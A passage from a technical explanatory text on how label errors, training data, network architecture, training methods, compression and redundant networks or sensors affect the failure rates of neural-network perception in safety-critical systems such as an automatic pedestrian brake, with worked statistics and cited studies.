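Developers can also use a trained network to look for mistakes in the labels. Software flags examples whose labels look doubtful given the network's output, and a person decides whether the label or the output is right. The consortium working for EASA tried an open-source tool of this kind, Cleanlab, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it flagged 120 label errors (0.2%). The researchers concluded that the tool reduces the cost of human review but cannot replace it. The tool requires a network that is already good, and they found it useful only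 for classification, in which the network assigns a whole image to a category.

A labelling error rate of 0.2% would hardly affect an ordinary accuracy score, but it is twice the 0.1% miss rate allowed for the hypothetical brake. Suppose a test contains 100,000 encounters labelled "pedestrian" and 200 of them show an empty road. A perfect network would correctly detect nobody in those 200, so it would appear to miss 0.2% of pedestrians and would fail the test. Reviewers can solve this by rechecking every apparent miss, since 200 recordings are not many.

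Pedestrians whom the annotators overlooked are harder to deal with. If the network misses them too, as with the wheelchair users left out of the labelling instructions, the test records no miss, so nobody is prompted to review the image. If such people account for 0.2% of all encounters, the test could show no misses while the true miss rate was double the target. Annotators and networks are likely to miss some of the same people, because a pedestrian in a dark coat at the edge of the headlights is hard for both to detect.

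Embacher and colleagues required their annotation company to label more than 98% of each batch correctly, and they checked a random tenth of the data themselves. This standard is demanding for a dataset of this size, but it still allows an error rate of almost 2%, about twenty times the miss rate allowed for the brake. Testing for very rare failures therefore requires much more accurate labels than training does, or several independent sources of ground truth, such as a second sensor.

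Label errors are also more common for some conditions than for others. In a public dataset of bone and joint X-rays, a radiologist's review found that 92% of the images with fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that do not matter for the patient's treatment, and that the labels then omit them too.

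### Altered and generated images

Augmentation adds altered copies of real examples to the training data. Developers flip, darken or blur an image and keep its label, so the network learns to ignore the change. The method takes little effort but only varies what the original already contains. For example, darkening a daytime street does not add headlight glare or the reflective strips that some people wear at night.

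The consortium working for EASA examined augmentation on Airbus photographs of damaged aircraft. The set was very uneven, with 3,659 training images of dents and only 28 of lightning strikes. Adding altered copies of the images made the data denser but less widely spread, which the researchers interpreted as a gain in completeness and a loss in representativeness. They also found that the pattern of active units in the network on the test images looked the same with and without augmentation, and concluded that the network had not learned from the extra images.

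Copying the 28 photographs of lightning strikes does not add new examples. Testing is even more limited, since the test set contained only three. A network that found all three could still miss as many as 63% of strikes in general, at the usual 95% confidence level.

An image generator can place an object in scenes where no camera recorded it. *M4World* (2026) applies this to trucks carrying large trees, which are almost invisible from behind because the branches cover them. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. The researchers took a video generator they had trained on ordinary driving and adapted it using a half-and-half mix of those clips and ordinary footage. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks in varied scenes and added them to 50,000 real clips. In a test, a detector trained on the real clips alone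 found 1.0% of the tree-hauling trucks, and adding the generated clips raised this to 69.7%.

The gain is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but it is less clear how widely it applies. The test had 99 labelled boxes, and at ten frames per second a single truck can produce that many in ten seconds. With so few real clips available, the boxes may show only a handful of trucks, possibly the same ones the researchers used to adapt the generator.

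Generated data also differ from real sensor data in ways that can matter to a detector. The *M4World* researchers asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge both kinds of video:

| Question | Real video, "yes" | Generated video, "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object of the right category? | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| Is the object clearly discernible? | 74.6% | 67.2% |
| Does it match its reference picture? | 87.0% | 62.7% |

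The gap is moderate for categories and large for individual appearance. However, these figures measure how the videos look to another network, and a detector may react to differences that network misses. For laser data, *M4World* reports that a standard technique for making a generator follow its instructions systematically shifts the generated distances, so the researchers replaced it. A detector trained on shifted distances could place a real obstacle too far away. Any such gap matters more when the system is also tested in simulation.

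### Failures that the average hides

All these methods depend on somebody knowing which cases to look for. Developers often do not know, and the classic evidence for this comes from medicine. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised groups on which a model performs differently.

A network that detects hip fractures in X-rays had an overall sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 98.1%. A radiologist then sorted the 643 test fractures into types. Sensitivity was 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on cervical fractures, a less common type. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but, by these figures, more than half of the misses.

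Their chest X-ray example is more alarming. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. A model trained on a public set of 112,120 images had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

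The drain is a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the data but does not cause it. Four fifths of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain, so a model that relied on drains could score well on average. But patients with a drain are already being treated, and the model was weakest on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Collecting twice as many images from the same hospitals would probably not fix this, because drains would be just as common in the new images.

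Other shortcuts come from the hospital. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 on chest X-ray models that performed worse on images from other hospitals, and DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that models for detecting Covid-19 had also learned shortcuts. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists artefacts specific to one site among the known causes of such failures and notes that developers' information about patients does not always identify the groups on which models fail. Checking results by age, sex and hospital is therefore worthwhile but can miss a group on which the model fails.

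Researchers have tried to find such groups automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered images by the network's internal representation of them. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors contained drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not usefully separate the known groups.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that a network's internal representation is poorly suited to finding failure modes, because training teaches the network to suppress exactly the irregularities that may cause its errors. They therefore calculated from each X-ray image how much of the signal is coarse structure and how much is fine detail, then clustered images with similar profiles. They trained models on X-rays from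 one American hospital system and tested them on four datasets, three of which came from other sources.

Some variation between clusters would arise by chance, so Halimi and colleagues also divided the images at random into groups with the same sizes and proportions of disease. Performance varied more between the real clusters than between the random groups, at times nearly twice as much. Results were often much worse for images with unusual profiles, but in a few cases they were better. An unusual profile is therefore a reason to examine an image more closely, but it does not by itself show that the model will fail. The differences also had no obvious visual or demographic explanation, which makes it hard to know what new data to collect.

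### Known and unknown failures

A developer might reply that none of this is an argument against collecting better data. Once someone finds a failure, targeted data can remove most of it, as happened with the tree-hauling trucks. Repeating this often enough should make the remaining failures very rare.

The reply is right about known failures, although the improved detector still missed three trucks in ten. The same experiment is less encouraging about unknown failures. The detector missed 99% of these trucks before the generated clips and found most of them after, but its score on the ordinary test set rose only from 66.7% to 66.8%. That score did not reveal the failure, and it would not reveal others like it.

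Statistics offers a rough way to estimate how much remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, takes the share of observations that belong to kinds seen exactly once and uses it as the probability that the next observation will be of an entirely new kind. Suppose the brake's manufacturer records 10,000 random encounters and sorts them by kind, and 40 are the only example of their kind. Then about

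40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%

of future encounters will be of a kind that the collection lacks. The brake may miss only 0.1% of encounters. Even if it never failed on a familiar kind, it would have to handle at least three quarters of the unfamiliar ones correctly, and the collection contains no examples on which to test that.

The figure depends on how finely people divide encounters into kinds, and it is valid only if the recordings are a random sample of real driving, which mined data are not. It may also be too low, because if the manufacturer finds encounters by searching for footage in which the network detected a pedestrian, the count leaves out people the network always misses.

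## Improving the architecture and the training

Developers can also change the network's architecture or training. In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) found 54 methods in the research literature for making networks fit for such uses. They wanted a catalogue of engineering practices that justify confidence in a low failure rate, like the one that already exists for safety software. Such a catalogue requires evidence linking each method to the resulting failure rate, but most of the evidence on these methods is a change in a benchmark score.

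### Larger networks and broader pretraining

A larger network has more weights and can represent finer distinctions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detectors included the small and medium versions of YOLOv8, a widely used model that finds and classifies objects in a single pass.

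| | Small version | Medium version |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, clear days | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Average precision, mean of the four bad conditions | 43.7% | 50.1% |
| Pedestrian recall, clear days | 44.6% | 54.4% |
| Pedestrian recall, night | 25.1% | 31.7% |

The larger network does better in every row, but it still misses more than two thirds of the pedestrians at night. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once. Their bad-weather images also come from a different dataset, so unfamiliar streets and cameras may explain part of the drop in performance.

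They also rank the detectors by a robustness index, the average precision in bad conditions divided by that on clear days. An older design, Faster R-CNN, comes first with 0.80, ahead of the medium YOLOv8 with 0.75, but its average precision is lower than YOLOv8's both on clear days (56%) and in bad conditions (45%). The index also rises when the clear-day score falls, so a weaker detector can rank higher.

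Pretraining means training a network on a large, varied collection of data before fine-tuning it on a specific task. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested a standard image classifier and a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, the larger network scored 86.2% and the standard one 75.9%. On heavily pixelated copies, the scores were 55.5% and 19.7%. The larger network's advantage was much greater on the pixelated copies, but the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

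Large general-purpose vision models are often too slow for a car's computer. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) found that one such model, SAM3, was the most accurate of three detectors across 25 combinations of route, weather and light. They used SAM3 to label driving images automatically, then trained a smaller network, YOLOv8, on those labels. Average precision was 16% higher overall and 29% higher in motorway fog. YOLOv8 also learns SAM3's mistakes, because wherever SAM3 overlooks a pedestrian, the labels train YOLOv8 to detect nobody there.

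### Regularisation and the choice of loss

A network with many weights can memorise its training images, including their accidental details. Measures that discourage this are called regularisation. In weight decay, developers add a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which favours smoother solutions. In dropout, the training software switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Both often raise the score on new images similar to the training images.

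Developers can also change the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If the invented brake's network outputs a probability p that a pedestrian is present, the usual loss is −log p for an image with a pedestrian and −log(1 − p) for one without. A cost-sensitive loss multiplies the first term by a weight w, so that a miss costs more than a false alarm. Suppose that 5% of the images that look a certain way contain a pedestrian. The usual loss is lowest when the network outputs 5% for them. The weighted loss is lowest at

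p = 0.05w ÷ (0.05w + 0.95),

which is about 51% for w = 20. A car that brakes above 50% would now brake for such images.

A developer could get the same result by keeping the usual loss and braking whenever the predicted probability of a pedestrian is above about 4.8%. Weighting helps more when the network is too small to get everything right, because it determines which errors remain. With weighting, though, the output is no longer the probability of a pedestrian, which is a problem if other software treats it as one.

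Ordinary training minimises the mean loss over all examples, so a rare group has little influence. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the earlier example, a software update raised recall slightly on ordinary roads but lowered it sharply on unlit country roads. The update improves average recall but fails a worst-group criterion.

A worst-group loss works only for groups that somebody has defined, so it would not have helped with the chest drains unless a radiologist had already noticed them. It can also fail when a group is small, because a large network can memorise its few training images of unlit roads. The training loss for that group then falls to almost zero even though the network still fails on new images. Developers therefore combine worst-group losses with strong regularisation and check each group on images held out from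 training.

Related methods train on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for patterns that hold in all of them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several comparisons on two standard test suites in which none of these methods consistently beat ordinary training.

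### Adversarial training

Attackers can change an image so slightly that people do not notice, yet make a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such images to the training. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes it as a "min-max" problem, which in its usual form is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) in S of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

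Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and S is the training set. The network f has weights θ, and L is the loss. The change to the image is δ, and its size ‖δ‖ can be at most γ. The inner part finds the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so the training software approximates it by altering the image in several small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss. With ten steps, each weight update takes about eleven rounds of computation instead of one.

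Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 published models from 2018 to 2024 by comparing most of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. In three of its four groups, the attacker may change each colour value by up to a fixed number of steps on a scale of 255. In the fourth, the limit applies to the change as a whole. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

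| Image set and permitted change | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the whole change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture for every entry. For CIFAR-100, the loss falls to 14.0 points if he counts only exact matches. The averages also include early, weak models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack.

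Training a network to resist stronger attacks can reduce its ordinary accuracy with little gain in robustness. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 82.1% to 77.6% when researchers used a stronger adversary in the later part of training, while accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose by only 0.2 points.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the threat. Hardly any of the brake's encounters involve someone tampering with the camera image, so a loss of ordinary recall could lead to more deaths than the added resistance prevents. Zhao argues that when nobody is attacking, the proportion of likely changes that are harmful matters more than whether a harmful change exists. If one in a billion random disturbances to an image causes a miss, the network fails the adversarial test on that image, but ordinary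 sensor noise would almost never trigger the error. He proposes training that targets the proportion of harmful changes instead, but gives no results.

The limit of 8 steps out of 255 also excludes nightfall, which alters most colour values by far more. A network could therefore detect a pedestrian in a daytime image under every permitted change and still miss the same person after dark.

### Building in constraints

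Engineers often know facts about the world that a network would otherwise have to infer from examples. Suppose the brake's network also estimates the distance to a pedestrian. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.39 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, so a person standing in its path must be 1.39 metres nearer in the second frame. If the network outputs 30.0 metres and then 29.9, at least one estimate is wrong. Developers can add a penalty to the loss,

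λ(d₁ − d₂ − vt)²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the two estimates, v is the car's speed, t is the time between frames and λ sets how much the constraint counts. Nobody has to label the distances for this to work. Logical rules can serve in the same way, for example a penalty whenever the network labels one object as both a pedestrian and a lorry.

Penalizing constraint violations during training makes them rarer on the training data but cannot rule them out on new inputs. To rule them out, the constraint has to be part of the architecture. Suppose a network chooses the braking force from the car's speed and the distance. If no weight on any path from the speed input to the output is negative, and the activation functions never decrease, then the braking force at a given distance can never fall as the speed rises. This guarantee holds for every input, including inputs the developers did not anticipate.

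A constraint covers only what it states. For example, a network that never detects anybody violates neither the distance rule nor the speed rule. Constraints are most useful where engineers can write down the right behaviour, as in control. They are less useful for recognising a pedestrian, because nobody can fully specify that task.

### Fitting the network to its hardware

A car's computer has limited memory, power and time, so developers usually compress a network before installing it. In pruning, they remove weights or whole units that seem to contribute little, and often retrain what is left. In quantisation, they store the weights with fewer digits. For example, 8 bits can represent 256 values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart and rounding moves each weight by up to 0.0039.

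Most of the small errors introduced by compression cancel out, and the average score may hardly change. But an image in which the original network only just detected a pedestrian can fall below the detection threshold. If compression lowers the brake's recall per encounter from 99.9% to 99.8%, the miss rate doubles and the brake no longer meets its target. The network's behaviour can also change while its score stays the same. Both versions could miss 100 encounters in 100,000 but share only 60 of those misses, so the compressed network would miss 40 pedestrians whom the original would have found. If most of those 40 are wearing dark clothing, the harm may fall mainly on one group. Developers therefore need to repeat the safety tests on the compressed network, running on the computer that the car will use.

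That computer can also fail. Radiation or a worn memory cell can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to swamp every other signal in the network. The other 30 possible flips leave the weight between −0.5 and 1, so a random flip is much less likely to be disastrous than one an attacker chooses. In the 8-bit format above, the worst flip changes a weight by about 1, so quantisation limits the damage.

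A flip in a temporary result affects one frame, and the brake's rule requiring three detections out of five can tolerate it, but a flip in a stored weight affects every frame until the computer reloads the network, so voting over frames does not help.

Engineers have good protections against such faults. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data so it can repair any single flipped bit and typically detect two. Software can check the stored weights against a checksum at regular intervals and cap values that exceed anything seen in testing. Capping replaces an absurd value with a plausible one, though, so the output may still be wrong without anyone noticing. A second computer running the same network also helps, because it is unlikely to suffer the same flip at the same time. None of these protections corrects a mistake that the network learned in training.

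### Equal scores, different behaviour

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the standard image classifier that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and 11 points on pixelated ones.

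The ordinary score barely predicted how well a copy would handle pixelation, and copies that handled one kind of disturbance well were not reliably better at handling another. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on familiar data but differ in other respects. Testing on familiar data can't distinguish these networks, so which one the developer gets depends on chance.

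Pretraining did not remove the variation between copies. On low-contrast images, copies of the large pretrained network were far more accurate than the standard ones (46% against 9%), but their accuracy also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8. It varied even though these copies shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the randomness of the final training.

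In a medical example closer to actual use, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, each with a different random seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images does not fully explain the difference. Two versions whose confidence scores were about equally reliable on all four familiar cameras clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

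Evidence from a stress test therefore applies to the set of weights that was tested. If a manufacturer tests a network in fog and then retrains it with the same code and data, the fog results no longer apply automatically. Choosing the seed with the best ordinary test score does not help much. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier finding that seeds that did better on one test set did not, on average, do better on a second. Its own experiments found far larger differences between seeds in certified robustness, where a proof rules out errors from small changes to an input.

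Seeds also make it harder to tell whether a new method is an improvement at all. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add this variation to the usual sampling error:

total variance = sampling variance + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. If both are 1 point, then even an unlimited test set leaves a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4 points. One method would have to lead by about 2.3 points before the chance that it is really the worse one fell below 5%. With test sets of realistic size, Sanchez and colleagues put the requirement at more than 3 points for medical imaging. They took their estimate of the variation from small datasets and expect it to be lower for large ones. Developers can also reduce it by training each method several times and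 comparing the averages, but a car runs one of those networks and not the average of their scores.

### Does accuracy carry over to new conditions?

Other evidence is more encouraging. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on both familiar data and data from changed conditions, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from new locations. In most cases, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate in the changed conditions, and the relationship was almost a straight line once the accuracies were rescaled. Using more training data, training for longer or changing the regularisation moved a model along the line but not off it, so each helped in new conditions only as far as it helped in familiar ones.

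The two findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from poor to excellent, and over that range better models do better almost everywhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same accuracy on familiar data. Those models all sit at one point along the line, so they differ only in their scatter around it. A manufacturer choosing between finished versions of the brake is usually also comparing models with similar accuracy on familiar data. The line also describes average accuracy, and a difference between 99.8% and 99.9% recall would be too small to see on it, even though that difference determines whether the brake meets its target.

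Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Networks that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong augmentation of the training images reduced it considerably.

Later work suggests that a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also hide failures. Salaudeen and colleagues tested 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Over all 71,433 images, the correlation was 0.86. They then used an optimisation method to search for images on which the correlation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 where it was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on this subset. For example,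 models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subset on models they had not used in the search, because a method that looks for such images might find some in any dataset. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and in a set of drawings, the largest subset with a clearly reversed correlation was only 6% of the images. The result is therefore probably a real feature of the X-ray data, but it does not show that most datasets behave this way.

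One likely cause is a shortcut of the kind described earlier, which raises accuracy where it works and lowers it elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation between accuracies on different groups is crescent-shaped when the data contain such shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make the correlation negative. To fit the wrong labels, a network has to use irrelevant details, which change in a new environment.

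Success on one difficult test may not predict success on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) evaluated language models on seven test sets and, after removing the effect of performance on familiar data, found no clear pattern linking success on one unfamiliar set to success on another. The results on pixelated photographs suggest the same for images.

A higher score on a robustness benchmark is evidence that a network better resists the disturbances in that benchmark, at the strengths tested. If a new version of a car's automatic braking system misses half as many pedestrians in simulated fog and rain, the manufacturer can claim an improvement in fog and rain of that kind, provided the simulation is realistic and the tested weights are the ones installed in the car. Other conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, need separate tests.

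## Combining several networks or sensors

Two copies of a network trained from different seeds can have the same score and still miss different pedestrians. Engineers can use this difference by combining the outputs of several networks, or of several kinds of sensor. They do this to raise average accuracy and to keep the system working when one part fails. A design that raises average accuracy may not keep the system working after such a failure.

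### Averaging, voting and fusion

In an averaging ensemble, developers train several networks for the same task and average their outputs, so that errors peculiar to one member partly cancel. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average over M members has variance

σ² × [1 + (M − 1)ρ] ÷ M.

Averaging five ensemble members with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single member's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to three fifths, and adding more members can't bring it below half. Developers can also treat disagreement between members as a sign of uncertainty, but they usually average to get a better score.

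When the outputs of several networks are averaged, one faulty network can change the decision. Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.02 that a pedestrian is present, the last because a memory fault has corrupted the third network's weights. The average is 0.39, so a car that brakes above 0.5 does not brake. Under a majority vote, the car brakes because two of the three probabilities are above 0.5.

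Voting on software outputs comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the results. The voting rule strongly affects the error rates. If three networks each miss 1% of pedestrians and raise a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent, then braking whenever any one of them detects a pedestrian almost eliminates misses but triples the false alarms. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but triples the misses. A majority vote reduces both rates to about 0.03%.

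With two programs there is no majority, so engineers treat a disagreement as a failure and put the system in a safe state. Swedish railways used two programs for signal control and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. A car on a motorway has no equivalent of a red signal, because braking hard at every disagreement would endanger the traffic behind.

Sensor fusion combines cameras with radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser pulses. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and software merges the results. In feature-level fusion, a single network merges its internal representations of each sensor's data before detecting objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues measured an average precision of 55.0% for a camera detector, 65.5% for a lidar detector and 66.7% for late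 fusion. Four feature-level detectors scored between 67.3% and 72.1%.

Feature-level fusion therefore has the best average score, but it no longer has separate channels, meaning complete paths from sensor to output. Learned weights set how much each sensor contributes at each location, and Cao and colleagues object that nobody can query those weights before deployment. If the camera fails, the merged network may receive a combination of inputs that was absent from its training data. Late fusion is somewhat less accurate, but its lidar detector would keep working as before.

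### When both channels miss

Suppose the invented brake has a camera channel and a radar channel, and the car brakes if either detects a pedestrian. Each misses an encounter with probability p. Record a miss as 1 and a detection as 0, so that each channel's record has variance p(1 − p). The correlation r between the two records is then

r = [P(both miss) − p²] ÷ [p(1 − p)],

and rearranging gives

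P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If each channel misses a fraction p = 0.01 of encounters and the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.0001 of encounters. If the misses have a correlation of r = 0.3, that fraction is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0031, about 31 times as high. The brake would meet its target of 0.001 only if r were below about 0.09.

When p is small, the second term is close to r·p and dominates once r exceeds p. Adding the second channel then reduces the miss rate by a factor of about 1/r at best, however good both channels are. Halving p from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts the rate at which both channels miss to a quarter if the channels are independent, but only to about half if r stays at 0.3.

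### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped that separate development would make r negligible. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

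Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates. A program from California failed on all 323 cases where one program from Virginia failed. Some of the shared faults came from the same mistake in reasoning. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking at the angle between them, but considered only one of the two angles that points on a line can form.

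Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result because they had tested only one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that such systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they do not work.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already supplied an explanation that requires no contact between the programmers at all. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs in real use,

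P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average of θ. The variance takes the place of r·p(1 − p) in the earlier formula. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is an implausible condition for almost any task.

The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose that 99% of the brake's encounters are easy and 1% are hard, and that each of two networks misses 0.5% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. Within each group, the networks fail independently. Each network then misses about 1% of all encounters, but both miss about 0.25%, some 25 times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all encounters. Now suppose developers reduce each network's miss rate on easy encounters from 0.5% to 0.05%. Each network's overall miss rate nearly halves, to 0.55%, and the correlation between their misses rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The pair is hardly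 any safer, because almost all the double misses were on hard encounters, and the rate at which both miss stays at about 0.25%.

It is better to choose channels that tend to fail on different inputs. Darkness, for example, impairs a camera but has little effect on radar. If the two channels have difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂, the covariance between them replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be small or even negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* generalises Eckhardt and Lee's model in this way and shows that diverse development methods lower the probability of simultaneous failure.

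### How far the errors of neural networks overlap

Networks usually have more in common than the students' programs did. Developers often start from the same pretrained network, called a base here, and train only the output stage separately. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences for medical segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to, say, a polyp or a heart chamber. They trained four output stages with different seeds on each of 11 pretrained bases and compared the scores image by image.

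Networks built on the same base, or on two closely related ones, did badly on the same images. The correlation between their scores was 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs. Hard images explain some of the overlap but apparently not the difference between the two groups of pairs, which remained when Choi and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each image. Among five bases with the same broad architecture but different pretraining, the correlation was 0.24 to 0.78, so changing the pretraining lowered the correlation even without a new architecture.

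They also counted any score in roughly the worst third as a failure, and calculated how many independent networks a pool of four was equivalent to. The formula, M ÷ [1 + (M − 1)ρ], is the reciprocal of the one for averaging. Pools of four networks on four different bases were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent networks, depending on the task. Fine-tuning the bases did not consistently raise this number.

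Sharing a base can also make networks more likely to fail together, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows in a short proof. Suppose half of all available bases lead to networks that miss wheelchair users 2% of the time, and the other half to networks that miss them 18% of the time. The average miss rate is 10%, so two networks on separately chosen bases both miss 1% of the time. Two networks on the same base both miss 1.64% of the time, even if everything after the base is independent. Repeating only the last stage of training generally cannot fix a blind spot that comes from the base.

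*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) combined up to five different object detection networks in a driving simulator. One network was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false alarms. Two networks were both wrong on 9.6%, and all five were wrong on 4.4%. If five networks each had the first one's error rate and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 0.03%.

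Architecture made a clear difference. If the two detectors in each pair are assumed to be equally accurate, the reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.72 between two versions of the YOLO detector and about 0.20 between two detectors of unrelated design. Giving one network images from five cameras mounted side by side helped less than using five networks, and left 9.7% of errors in common.

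The voting rule must also select the correct network's output. When at least half the networks had to agree, four networks achieved an average precision of 60.9%, only slightly above the 58.8% of the best single network. Adding a fifth, weaker network lowered average precision to 55.9%, even though errors shared by all the networks became rarer.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) likewise found, in smaller experiments on image and text classification, that similar algorithms trained on the same data tend to make the same errors. More troublingly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agreed on wrong answers more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between language models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation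 is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. It is not known whether pedestrian detectors also become more alike as they improve, but Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect it.

### Different sensors

Sensors that work on different physical principles should make fewer of the same errors. Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over a public driving dataset and recorded which objects each one found. The correlations below are calculated from their counts.

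| | Pedestrians, all distances | All objects within 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 57.9% | 18.7% |
| Lidar misses | 50.8% | 15.6% |
| Both would miss if independent | 29.4% | 2.9% |
| Both miss | 37.1% | 5.2% |
| Correlation | 0.31 | 0.16 |

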